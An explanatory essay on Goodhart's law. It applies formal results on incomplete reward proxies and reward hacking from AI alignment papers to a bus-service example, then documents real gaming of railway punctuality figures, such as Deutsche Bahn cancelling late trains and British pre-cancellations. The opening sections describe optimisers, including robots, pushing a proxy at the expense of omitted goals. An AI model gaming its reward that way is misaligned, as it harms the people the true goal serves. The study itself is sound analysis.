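An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which it is. For any level of utility, however low, any proxy of this kind and any attribute the proxy omits, optimisation will end with utility at or below that level, whatever the starting point, if the attribute's floor is low enough. This holds exactly when, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad.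 If this condition fails, then for some level u there is a proxy that a robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or better.

Diminishing returns are the most familiar way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if each extra unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed amount. The nine-unit service meets these requirements. Its sensitivity for punctuality is 1/(2√a), which falls from 0.5 at one unit to 0.17 at nine.

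The legal minimum keeps the value of the nine-unit service from falling below 3.00, though, so a floor is itself a remedy. If the contract required at least two units each of stops and safety, the operator would end at (5, 2, 2), worth 5.06, and the city would gain even though the bonus still rewarded only punctuality. Any floor above 1.78 units would leave the city better off than at the start. Inspectors would have to check the floor, so the city would still be measuring these attributes, but a pass-or-fail inspection is cheaper than a monthly score. Attributes that nobody thought to put in the contract would remain unprotected.

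The theorem describes the end state of optimisation, but not how long it takes to reach it. It also assumes that the proxy never changes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat as the mistake to correct.

### Changing the list in time

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a true gain. In the nine-unit example, this keeps the operator at (1, 4, 4), because it has no spare units to add to punctuality. The rule is safe, but it achieves nothing unless some resources are idle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that nobody knows how to hold constant a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

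The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This fails against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a great deal of safety for a tiny gain in punctuality, so the human does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces the omitted attributes only as far as this helps it increase the rewarded ones. The human should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Utility is certain to rise as long as the robot changes the attributes only slightly before the next review.

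For the bus service at (1, 4, 4), the sensitivities are 0.5 for punctuality and 0.25 for each of the others, so the city was right to start by rewarding punctuality. It made a mistake by continuing to do so, because at (3, 3, 3) all three sensitivities are 0.29 and no single indicator can guarantee further improvement.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome. At each review, the human rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes, weighted as the human values them, and the robot does not change the others. The bus operator would first balance punctuality against stops, reaching (2.5, 2.5, 4), then punctuality against safety, reaching (3.25, 2.5, 3.25), and so on towards (3, 3, 3). The first step brings the value to 5.16. The city gets the same outcome as it would from rewarding the complete list, although it never rewards more than two attributes at a time.

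The human in this model sees the whole state at every review and knows what each attribute is worth. Only the robot's objective is incomplete. But a city often leaves safety margins or abandoned journeys off its list because it lacks information about them, and then it can't tell when to change the list. That information has to come from outside the indicators, which is the main reason to evaluate a service with several kinds of evidence.

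Indicators also need more frequent review when the system being measured can adapt quickly. A ten-year bus contract with a fixed punctuality bonus gives the operator ten years to find ways to game the measure. Scheduling software that retrains every night could find them in weeks.

### Shared causes, spare resources and early stopping

Improving one attribute sometimes improves another. Replacing worn brakes, for example, makes buses safer and less likely to break down. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for this, because C₁₂ is negative when work on one task makes the other easier. If the ratio in the earlier example is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the best bonus rises from 6 to 14, so the city should pay more for punctuality than it would if punctuality were all it cared about.

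Support of this kind can cancel the harm if it is large enough. Suppose every unit put into punctuality adds half a unit of safety as a by-product. An operator that puts all nine units into punctuality then delivers (9, 0, 4.5), worth 5.12, slightly more than at the start. But the by-product will probably run out, since there are only so many worn parts to replace. If it stops at two units of safety, the same operator delivers (9, 0, 2), worth 4.41. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that more of any attribute always uses up resources. That assumption is more plausible for a service that has already made the easy improvements.

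An operator may also have unused resources. If it has 12 units and uses only nine, it can respond to a punctuality bonus by putting the other three to work. It moves from (1, 4, 4) to (4, 4, 4), worth 6.00, and nobody loses anything. To put more into punctuality after that, it has to take units from stops and safety, like any other operator. If it moves all of them, it reaches (12, 0, 0), worth 3.46.

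A bonus can also make people work harder. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent chooses both how much to work and what to work on, whereas the nine-unit example fixes the amount of work. But an operator who put all its effort into punctuality would need 25 units, far more than nine, to match the original 5.00.

Early stopping is probably the most important of the three objections in practice. Few managers push an indicator to its limit, because they face other pressures. A target can also stop them. If the city pays for punctuality only up to three units, the operator has no reason to go further, and the service stays at its best. But the city has to know that three is the right number, and it can't learn this from the punctuality figure. A target of seven would look more ambitious but lead to a service worth 4.65. If the city raises the target each year, operators move further along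 the table even if the first target was well chosen.

### When over-optimisation is harmless

Optimisation can also mean selecting the candidates that score highest. The model that explained the prize-winning depot applies here too. It is M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. The city keeps only candidates with M above some threshold, then keeps raising the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define four outcomes in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

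| Outcome | Among the top scorers | Average value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | A higher score still indicates a better candidate | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Scores gradually stop telling candidates apart | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

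By analogy, the effect is strong when the bus service has one indicator, because 3.00 is the lowest value nine fully used units can have. With two indicators, it is weak.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the effect is benign when the goal and the discrepancy follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. As the threshold m rises, the average goal of the selected candidates approaches

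(V + K) / (V + W + 2K) × m

where V is the variance of the goal, W the variance of the discrepancy and K their covariance, with averages set to zero. If K is zero, this is the same fraction that pulled the winning depot back towards the average. A city that picks ever more extreme winners therefore keeps getting better depots.

The condition on the variances matters because with V = 1, W = 4 and K = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and higher scores bring worse service. This could describe operators who gain punctuality mainly in ways that hurt passengers. But with these values the indicator and the goal already move in opposite directions on ordinary days, so anyone who compared them in past data would notice. If everything were normally distributed, an indicator that tracked the goal in ordinary times would never become harmful at the extremes.

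The danger comes from other distributions, especially those with heavy tails. In a normal distribution, very large values are so rare that they hardly matter, but a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Under a power law, for instance, doubling the size of an error might make it eight times rarer, whatever its size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, point out that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because just one of them is extreme.

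Suppose a city ranks permit officers by decisions per day. Careful officers decide between 20 and 40 cases, and the best of them are both quick and accurate. A few others have discovered that they can send a standard refusal without opening the file, and they decide 500. If the city promotes everyone above 35, it gets mostly good officers, but if it promotes only those above 400, it gets only officers who don't read the files, because almost all of a score that high is error rather than good work.

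Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average goal to its level without selection. If an independent error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a bounded goal with power-law errors. As the threshold rises, the average goal first increases, then drops sharply and returns to its level without selection. They call this effect strong because measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. By the 2025 definitions, it is weak.

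El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be when errors have such tails. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, the selected fraction shouldn't be much smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, which most officials would consider high, that is about half of all candidates. With 0.99 it is 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires 0.99995. So if planning software generates 1,000 timetables and its simulation correlates with real service at 0.9, choosing at random from the better half may be wiser than choosing the one that scores highest. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring timetable remains the best choice.

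A strong effect in the 2025 sense requires large errors to coincide with low values of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which low values of the goal make large errors more likely, and selection drives the goal's average to its minimum of zero. A lighter tail makes the average fall faster in this case, so the thickness of the tail doesn't determine the damage by itself. The permit office fits this pattern if the officers who refuse applications without reading them also serve residents worst, as they surely do.

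Most of the reassuring results assume that error and goal are independent, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption seems not to hold in practice. It fails most clearly when someone is gaming the indicator. When an operator pads a timetable, the error is large because the service got worse. A city can rely on these results when scores differ because of luck and measurement noise, but much less when operators can choose the error.

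### Proxies that nobody can hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines the stricter question of whether a proxy can be safe however people optimise it. The paper compares policies, meaning complete rules for what to do in each situation. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy is higher for one and the true value is higher for the other. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching policies can never raise the proxy while lowering the true value.

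"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. At worst, the robot cleans one of those rooms instead of the kitchen, which leaves the owner no worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer. In this example, omissions are harmless as long as everything left out matters no more in total than any single item counted, a condition that a city's indicators would rarely meet.

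Inexact weights can do damage too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot may clean the other two rooms instead and lose value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a reward for an intermediate step makes an optimiser stay at that step permanently, even though it is only a twentieth of the reward for the real aim. The same could happen in a permit office that earned €100 for each decision and €5 for each day on which it asked an applicant for more documents. If a new case arrived only 30 days after each decision, deciding would bring in about €3.30 a day and asking for documents every day would bring in €5, so an office that maximised its income would never decide a case.

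Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies when an optimiser can choose from all policies, or from any set in which it can vary its policy slightly in every direction. In these cases, the only unhackable proxies are useless ones, which give every policy the same score, and perfect ones, which rank all policies exactly as the true value does.

Indicators can rank individual policies correctly and still misrank mixtures of them. Suppose a bus line can be run in three ways, with true values of 10, 6 and 0 and punctuality scores of 10, 4 and 0. Value and score give the same ranking. But if the operator runs the line in the best way on half the days and in the worst way on the others, both value and score average 5. This mixture scores higher than the middle option (5 against 4), although it is worse for passengers (5 against 6). Only a score of exactly 6 for the middle option would prevent every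 such reversal, and then the score would simply equal the true value. Limiting the choice to policies that already score well doesn't help, because the operator can still mix those.

For a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither useless nor perfect. In the bus example, the punctuality score is safe if the city permits only the three pure ways of running the line. Limiting an operator to a few approved timetables therefore gives better protection than leaving it complete freedom under the same indicator. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the city's own indicator is one of the safe ones, and drivers will always have some freedom that no approved list covers.

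Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. A single reversed pair is enough for a proxy to fail their test, even if no real optimiser would come across it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, in which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy does worse on the true value than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must also correlate with the true value under that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in that sense.

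The two definitions give different results for the nine-unit service. Moving from (3, 3, 3) to (5, 2, 2) raises punctuality and lowers value, so punctuality is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Measured against the original service, (5, 2, 2) isn't hacking, because its value is 5.06 and the original's was 5.00, but (7, 1, 1) is. This looser test is closer to what a council wants to know, but it sets a low bar for an operator that took over a poor service and could have done much better.

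*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any mismatch between proxy and true value, however small, leaves room for some proxy that is catastrophic to optimise. It adds that the proxy in the proof is not particularly natural, and that most natural proxies should do well if they are accurate enough. This proof can't show whether a particular city's punctuality target is dangerous, which requires looking at what operators did once they had such a target.

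## Punctuality targets in public transport

Bus and rail operators usually report punctuality as a single percentage. Its meaning depends on how late a vehicle can be and still count as on time, where on the route the operator checks the time, which journeys it includes, and whether it counts vehicles or passengers. Each choice gives an operator a way to raise the figure without getting anyone to their destination sooner. Germany's Deutsche Bahn is unusually well documented because its dispatchers left written messages about why they cancelled trains and the company publishes two punctuality figures with different definitions.

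### How operators build the figure

Deutsche Bahn counts a train as punctual if it is at most five minutes and 59 seconds late. Switzerland's national railway uses a limit of three minutes, according to Logan's *Only 48,5% of DB long-distance trains were on time in October 2025*. For regional trains in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, the limit is three minutes and 59 seconds, according to the Kompetenzcenter Integraler Taktfahrplan NRW, a timetable-planning office there. A more generous limit raises the punctuality rate without making any train faster. Deutsche Bahn's *Investor Relations* page reports that 59% of its long-distance trains were less than six minutes late in the first half of 2026 and 76% were less than 15 minutes late. Switching from the six-minute limit to the 15-minute limit would therefore raise the company's reported rate by 17 percentage points.

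Operators also choose where along the route to measure punctuality. News reports often describe Deutsche Bahn's figure as the share of trains that reach their destination on time, but Abendzeitung's *Jeder dritte Fernverkehrszug der Bahn ist unpünktlich*, an agency report, describes it as the share of stops that trains reach on time. Suppose a train makes ten stops, reaches the first nine eight minutes late, and reaches the last on time because the timetable includes ten spare minutes before it. It scores 100% at the terminus but 10% across its stops. For regional trains, Deutsche Bahn now weights the figure by stops, so a train with 20 stops counts for more than one with five. This lowers the 2025 result from 89.2% to 88.7%.

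The denominator, meaning the journeys the operator counts, is probably the easiest part of a punctuality figure to exploit. Suppose a railway plans 100 trains and 60 of them run on time. If it cancels ten of the 40 late ones and counts only the trains that ran, its punctuality rises from 60% to 60/90, or 66.7%, although no more trains run on time and passengers have ten fewer to travel on. In general, the reported figure is p / (1 − c), where p is the share of planned trains that run on time and c is the share cancelled. Cancelling a late train raises c without changing p, so the figure rises. If the railway counted cancelled trains as late, the figure would stay at 60%.

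Deutsche Bahn leaves cancelled trains out of its punctuality figures. In *Punctuality*, a page of its interim report for 2025, the company explains that it compares scheduled and actual arrival times for "every performed train/bus run".

In *Zuverlässigkeit und Pünktlichkeit 2022*, VBB, the transport association for the Berlin region, counts a train that ran as cancelled if it was more than 59 minutes late, or later than the interval between trains on its line. On a line with a train every 20 minutes, a train 25 minutes late therefore counts as cancelled. This makes sense for passengers waiting on the platform, who would have caught the next train anyway. But keeping such a late train running doesn't improve the cancellation figure, so the rule gives dispatchers no reason to finish the journey for the passengers already on board.

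Measuring punctuality by the share of vehicles that run on time gives a full train the same weight as an empty one. If a train with 700 passengers is late and another with 100 is on time, half of the trains are punctual but only an eighth of the passengers are. The measure also leaves out the effect of missed connections, since a passenger whose train is seven minutes late may miss an hourly connection and arrive an hour late.

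Passenger punctuality deals with both problems. Deutsche Bahn has published such a figure since early 2024, according to tagesschau's summer 2024 report *Jeder dritte Fernzug ist verspätet*. Deutsche Bahn's *Development in the year under review* defines it as the share of passengers who reach the end of their booked trip less than 15 minutes late. Cancelled trains and missed connections count if they make the passenger that late, and the calculation allows for alternative routes, including local trains. The company bases the 15-minute threshold on its competition with long-distance buses and airlines.

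| Figure | Late from | Where the time counts | Cancelled trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bahn, long-distance trains | 6 minutes | Stops on the route | Left out |
| Deutsche Bahn, long-distance passengers | 15 minutes | End of the booked trip | Included through the delay they cause |
| Regional trains, North Rhine-Westphalia | 4 minutes | Points fixed by contract | Separate criterion |
| Regional trains, Berlin region | 5 minutes | Measuring points | Separate figure, which includes very late trains |

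The office in North Rhine-Westphalia publishes two versions of its punctuality figure. Its quarterly numbers take account of what authorities and operators have agreed in their contracts, while its annual report uses the actual delay passengers experienced.

### The dispatch messages of September 2025

On 16 September 2025, ICE 616, an express from Munich to Hamburg, was running very late and ended its journey in Cologne. The official reason was a sudden staff shortage, but the traffic control centre had written in an internal chat that the train was cancelled from Cologne "to improve the statistics". The news magazine Der Spiegel obtained the message and published it that week. watson's *Deutsche Bahn lässt Züge ausfallen*, a summary of the Spiegel report, describes a similar case five days earlier, when a train from Hamburg to Munich reached Cologne's Messe/Deutz station 144 minutes late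 and ended there. The dispatchers used the same phrase and told staff to refer passengers to other connections.

Employees told Der Spiegel that cancelling trains was a common way to improve the figures. osna.fm's *Train Punctuality* reports that Mario Reiß, head of the train drivers' union GDL, called it an "open secret" among railway staff. He isn't a neutral source, since the union is often in dispute with the company. The two messages are better evidence because their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. They show that at least one person in traffic control gave the statistics as a reason for cancelling trains, but not how often this happened.

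Deutsche Bahn denied manipulating its figures. According to ZDFheute's *Trickst die Deutsche Bahn bei der Pünktlichkeit?*, it called the employee's wording wrong and said it had spoken to him. It did not deny cancelling very late trains. It said that such a train takes up space on a crowded network and delays others, and that its crew may reach the legal limits on working time. It also said that it ends a train early only if passengers have an alternative, and that in both cases they had direct connections.

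These reasons are plausible. The working-time rules could reconcile the two explanations for ICE 616, because a crew that has to stop work in Cologne leaves the train without staff for the rest of the route. The chat message would then be a careless description of a decision made for other reasons. Congestion is a real problem too. The rail-sector working group Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026) proposed 22 measures that could work quickly, and it devoted whole chapters to overloaded hubs and better dispatching.

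But the reasons don't fit every case Der Spiegel described. Some cancelled trains went on for hundreds of kilometres without passengers because the company needed them elsewhere, according to blue News' *Deutsche Bahn cancels trains to improve statistics* (2025). An empty train takes up the same track as a full one and still needs a driver. Running it empty saves time at stations, and the company may have had no conductors for it. Otherwise, it's hard to see who gains apart from people who look at the punctuality figure. The company didn't answer when Der Spiegel asked why it leaves cancelled trains out of the figure, and its public punctuality page didn't mention the exclusion.

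### Why a dispatcher would care about the figure

Deutsche Bahn's managers can follow punctuality on a live dashboard and present it to the supervisory board. According to ZDFheute, the company also uses it to assess whole divisions. Deutsche Bahn's *Remuneration report* states that punctuality helps determine the short-term bonus, which goes to the management board, executives and other groups of employees, including some under collective agreements. From 2024, Deutsche Bahn reduced the weight of this bonus for board members and lowered its cap, but kept operational performance and customer satisfaction as its main criteria.

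Deutsche Bahn's *Targets* explains that the company breaks its annual punctuality target into quarterly, monthly and weekly ones. This gives managers earlier warning of problems, but it also means that someone is close to missing a target nearly every week. The company's operating rules also require everyone involved in operations to put safety first and punctuality second, ahead of all their other tasks, according to the *Punctuality* chapter of its annual report for 2025. A dispatcher who cancelled a late train "to improve the statistics" may have been following that instruction literally, not seeking any personal benefit.

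Cancelling one late train barely changes the punctuality rate. On a day with 973 long-distance trains, 60% of them on time, it adds only 0.06 percentage points. To raise that day's rate to 65%, the company would have to cancel about 75 late trains. Deliberate cancellation on that scale is unlikely because it would be crude and very visible, but cancelling fewer trains could still help a manager who was a fraction of a point short for the week.

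Deutsche Bahn missed its targets by far more than a few cancellations could have hidden. It had forecast long-distance punctuality of 65 to 70% for 2025 and ended the year at 60.1%. Dirk Flege of the rail lobby group Allianz pro Schiene still warned of false incentives for the board and wanted the company to re-examine the indicators behind its bonuses. Fixing them would take more than a better formula, because the government would use the same indicators to steer its rail strategy.

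### More cancellations in 2026

Deutsche Bahn fully or partly cancelled 8% of its long-distance trains in the first half of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. The transport ministry gave these figures in reply to a parliamentary question from the Green party, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Etwa jeder zwölfte Fernzug ganz oder teilweise ausgefallen*. Since 2019, the share had been higher only in the first half of 2024, when drivers were on strike and it reached 12%. A fuller version of the same agency report, published by finanzen.at under the same title (2026), includes the company's reply that only 3.6% of trains were cancelled without a replacement and that most passengers could continue their journey.

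An earlier count, from internal company data cited in osna.fm's *German Rail's Disruption Crisis*, is higher. It found that disruptions affected 107 of the 973 trains on an average day from January to May, or 11%, compared with 57 trains a year before. The extra month in the ministry's figure can't explain the gap, because if five months averaged 11%, the six-month average would exceed 9% even if June had no cancellations. The internal count must therefore include kinds of disruption that the ministry's doesn't. The ministry's figure is safer to use for cancellations, but both counts rose steeply.

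Punctuality fell over the same period, from 63.4% to 58.7% of the trains that ran. As a rough calculation, assuming that all the affected trains were cancelled over their whole route, which exaggerates the effect, the share of planned trains that ran on time fell from about 60.2% to 54.0%. That is a drop of 6.2 points instead of the reported 4.7. If the additional three percent of trains that were cancelled had all run late, the company would have reported 56.8%, so the increase in cancellations raised the 2026 figure by at most 1.9 points. Punctuality still fell despite this effect, but 1.9 points is roughly the improvement the company expects from a year's work on the quality of its trains.

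None of this shows why the company cancelled the trains. The company blamed a cold January and a hot June. The Green member of parliament Matthias Gastel blamed faults on the trains and asked for more reserve trains and staff at important hubs. The company replied that technical faults had fallen by more than half since 2019. An auditor with the company's records could test for gaming more directly. If dispatchers cancel trains to protect the network, cancellations should depend on congestion, crew hours and how soon the next train leaves. If they cancel trains to improve the punctuality figure, cancellations should become more frequent towards the end of a week in which punctuality is just below the target, and more of the cancelled trains should keep running empty.

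### Dropped stops and thinner timetables

Deutsche Bahn has also dropped stops from trains that were already full. This can be reasonable if nobody wants to get off and nobody waiting could get on. It also improves the punctuality figure, because the train saves a few minutes for its remaining stops and the dropped stop has no arrival time to count as late. Whether travellers gain overall depends on the same comparison as for the bus that skipped stops.

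The government and Deutsche Bahn have responded with a target for passenger information. By December 2026, the company is to give timely notice of more than 90% of dropped stops on its own services, according to the federal government's answer to parliament (Bundesregierung 2026). This should help travellers. In a paper on delay indicators, the Swiss public-transport association LITRA (2019) cites a German motoring club's finding that people mind delays most when nobody tells them about the delay. But the new target does not limit the number of dropped stops, and a control centre could meet it by deciding earlier to drop a stop that the train might still have made.

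Scheduling fewer trains would be a larger change. On a full network, a late train holds up the one behind it, which then misses its own slot at the next hub, so fewer trains could limit how far delays spread. A commission is looking into the idea and is due to report in early 2027. According to ZDFheute, fewer trains would relieve the overloaded tracks and run more punctually, but they would bring in less ticket revenue.

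Suppose ten trains an hour, with 400 passengers each, share a congested line. Removing one reduces the average delay on the other nine from 12 minutes to seven, which saves 9 × 400 × 5 = 18,000 passenger-minutes. If the 400 people from the removed train each lose half an hour, the loss is 12,000 passenger-minutes and travellers gain overall. If they each lose an hour, the loss is 24,000 and travellers are worse off overall. A planner with no punctuality target might well remove the train in the first case, so by the counterfactual test removing it there isn't gaming.

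Punctuality would improve in each of these situations, so neither of Deutsche Bahn's figures could be used to distinguish them. The figures do not count a train removed from the timetable as cancelled, or a person who now drives instead as delayed. To judge the commission's proposals, the government would also need to know how long people's journeys take from door to door and how many people have stopped making them by train.

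### What passenger punctuality leaves open

The press has sometimes mixed up the two German figures. For August 2025 ZDFheute gives 59.6% of trains less than six minutes late and 66.7% less than 15 minutes late, as if both counted trains. Blue News gives the same 66.7% as the share of passengers. The company's own numbers support blue News. In the first half of 2026, when its six-minute figure was 59%, the share of trains less than 15 minutes late was 76%, so a similar month in 2025 should also have produced something in the mid-seventies. As a passenger figure, 66.7% fits in with the rest of the series. (That it equals the result of the example with 90 trains is a coincidence.)

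| Period | Long-distance trains less than 6 minutes late | Passengers less than 15 minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 62.7% | 66.8% |
| June 2024 | 52.9% | 55.3% |
| 2024 | 62.5% | 67.4% |
| First half of 2025 | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| August 2025 | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| 2025 | 60.1% | 65.5% |

Reports of October 2025 conflict as well. Logan reports that 48.5% of long-distance trains were on time, while osna.fm's *German Rail's Long-Distance Trains Hit Record Low Punctuality* gives 51.5% and says the company confirmed it. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so Logan's is almost certainly the share of trains that were late. The company's half-year and annual results imply an average of about 57% for the second half of 2025, which is consistent with a very bad October but doesn't show which figure is right. By July 2026 punctuality was again only just over 50%, according to RTL's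 *Erneutes Bahn-Chaos im Juli* (2026).

The passenger figure in the table is always the higher of the two because its tolerance is more than twice as long. With the same tolerance of 15 minutes, 76% of trains were on time in early 2026, while the passenger figure for 2025 was 65.5%. The periods differ, so the gap of about ten points is only a rough guide to how much cancellations, missed connections and crowded late trains add to passengers' delays.

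Passenger punctuality closes the loophole in the denominator, because passengers whose train is cancelled still have to reach their destination and are still counted. The same threshold effect means it would have done little for the people on the train that ended in Cologne 144 minutes late, though. They were already far beyond the 15-minute limit, so the company could have kept them waiting another three hours without changing its passenger figure.

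An average delay in minutes would count the full length of a three-hour delay. But a few very long delays can dominate the average, so a month with one blocked line can look worse than a month of constant small delays. A railway could publish both the average delay and its punctuality rate. Switzerland's railway also reports the share of connections that passengers were able to make, which helps show where the long delays come from.

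The German passenger figure also covers only people with a ticket for a particular long-distance connection, so it can't include anyone who saw the departure board and went home. The company's main targets are still for trains. It aims for 60% of long-distance trains to run on time in 2026, and the transport ministry wants at least 70% in 2029 and eventually 90%. As long as these targets shape bonuses and budgets, publishing a better measure alongside them will affect how journalists judge the company more than how it runs trains.

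Customer satisfaction, which also counts towards the bonus, can improve even when punctuality gets worse. In 2025 passengers gave Deutsche Bahn's long-distance service a slightly better grade, 2.6 instead of 2.7 on a scale where lower is better, although both punctuality figures fell. The company credits its train staff and more comfortable seats, neither of which makes passengers arrive sooner.

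### Slack in the timetable

An operator can also make its trains more punctual by adding slack to the timetable. Deutsche Bahn has published some measures of this kind in its *Actions*. At hubs, it now gives customers earlier departure times, which creates a reserve for getting trains out on schedule. On the lines between hubs, it is introducing a "buffer minute". Both measures belong to larger packages that also include flexible turnarounds and higher speeds. The company credits the hub package with two points of long-distance punctuality in 2025 and the line package with one, but these figures don't show how much the slack contributes by itself.

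Adding slack isn't necessarily gaming. LITRA recommends adjusting timetables to the delays operators have experienced, and quotes a technical guideline according to which realistic timetables are a condition for reliable connections. If a train has needed 63 minutes on most days for years, a timetable that allows 60 misleads passengers.

Slack in the timetable means that everyone has to plan for a longer journey. One extra minute adds at most 100 minutes of travel time across 100 passengers, and less if the train would have been late anyway. If it keeps two of them from missing an hourly connection, it saves 120 minutes. Slack is therefore worthwhile where many people change trains, and much less so where nearly everyone gets off and walks home. The punctuality figure improves in both places because it leaves out the added journey time. A planner trying to raise the figure would put the extra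 minute wherever trains are most often six or seven minutes late, rather than before a busy interchange, where it would help passengers more.

Publishing average scheduled journey times next to punctuality would expose an operator that had improved its punctuality by scheduling longer journeys. Scheduled times can also rise at honest railways because of construction work and speed restrictions, and Deutsche Bahn planned 28,000 construction projects for 2026 alone. A rise is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation, which someone outside the company has to check.

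The company's estimates for its own measures may be accurate, but they are also hard to check because only overall punctuality can be observed. The company estimates that the five packages in *Actions* together raised punctuality by six points in 2025. Punctuality actually fell by 2.4 points that year, which would mean that other causes, such as failing infrastructure, lowered it by 8.4 points. For 2026, the company expects the packages to add another 5.8 points, but it expects overall punctuality to be 60%, no better than in 2025.

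### From the last stop to every stop

Indian Railways measures punctuality only at the terminus and counts a train as punctual if it arrives no more than 15 minutes late, according to a parliamentary report of February 2026. Delays at intermediate stops are therefore left out. Suppose a train on a thousand-kilometre route reaches a large city at the halfway point 90 minutes late, and the timetable has 80 spare minutes in the second half. The train reaches the terminus ten minutes late and counts as punctual, although everyone who got off in the city was an hour and a half late. This gives planners an incentive to put the spare time near the end of the route, where it does the least for most passengers.

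Britain used to count a train as punctual if it reached its final destination within five minutes of the timetable, or ten minutes for long-distance services. In 2019 the industry moved to a stricter measure, the share of recorded station stops that trains reach early or less than a minute late. Spare time in the timetable just before the terminus now improves the result at only one stop out of many, so there is much less reason to add it.

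The stricter measure also has problems. It treats a stop reached 90 seconds late the same as one reached an hour late, although most passengers would hardly notice a 90-second delay. The industry therefore also reports the shares of stops reached within three and within 15 minutes of the scheduled time. Operators can also respond to the measure by spreading slack in the timetable across every station, so that trains wait at platforms until their scheduled departure time.

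A train that skips a station to make up time doesn't reach that stop late, so Britain needs a separate measure of cancellations. That measure counts a train that runs only part of its route as half a cancellation. *Passenger rail performance* (2025), the official quarterly statistics, covers punctuality, reliability and causes of delay together. This is better than Germany's arrangement, because an operator that cancels late trains to improve its punctuality figure worsens its cancellation figure in the same publication. The statistics don't establish how many points of punctuality a cancellation is worth, and an operator whose contract puts more money on one of the figures has a reason to favour it.

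Operators found a gap in the measure of cancellations, which compares the trains that ran with the timetable as it stood at 10 p.m. the night before. An operator that knew by then it was short of drivers could remove trains from the next day's timetable, and they were not counted as cancelled. TransPennine Express, in the north of England, removed many trains this way in the winter of 2022–23, and passengers found that services they relied on had disappeared overnight. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, responded by publishing the number of these "pre-cancelled" trains.

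Early cancellation has some benefit for travellers. Someone who hears at nine in the evening that the 7:15 won't run can set an earlier alarm instead of finding out on the platform. A rule that punished early cancellation would encourage operators to wait until morning to cancel trains they already know won't run. Publishing the number of early cancellations avoids this, but an operator that cuts the same trains from the timetable a few months ahead has nothing to report.

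### Paying London's buses for regularity

When buses come every few minutes, most passengers don't look at the timetable. They want the buses to be evenly spaced and don't care whether a particular one is the 8:04 or the 8:10. Transport for London therefore pays the private companies that run its frequent routes according to excess waiting time, with a bonus for doing better than the contract standard and a deduction for doing worse.

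Excess waiting time is how much longer passengers wait on average than they would if every bus ran as planned. If people arrive at a stop at random, their average wait is

W = Σh² / (2 Σh)

where each h is the gap between one bus and the next. The gaps are squared because a long gap catches more people and also makes each of them wait longer. With a bus every ten minutes, the average wait is five minutes. If the same buses arrive in pairs, with gaps of two and 18 minutes, it is (4 + 324) / 40 = 8.2 minutes, so the excess is 3.2.

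This measure closes a loophole in Deutsche Bahn's, because a company can't improve its score by cancelling a late bus while people are still waiting at the stop. If it cancels one of six buses in an hour, one gap grows to 20 minutes and the average wait rises from 5 to 6.7 minutes. Padding the timetable doesn't help much either, since the score depends more on the spacing between buses than on whether they run exactly on time. Of the repairs to a punctuality measure, this one probably comes closest to what passengers at the stop care about.

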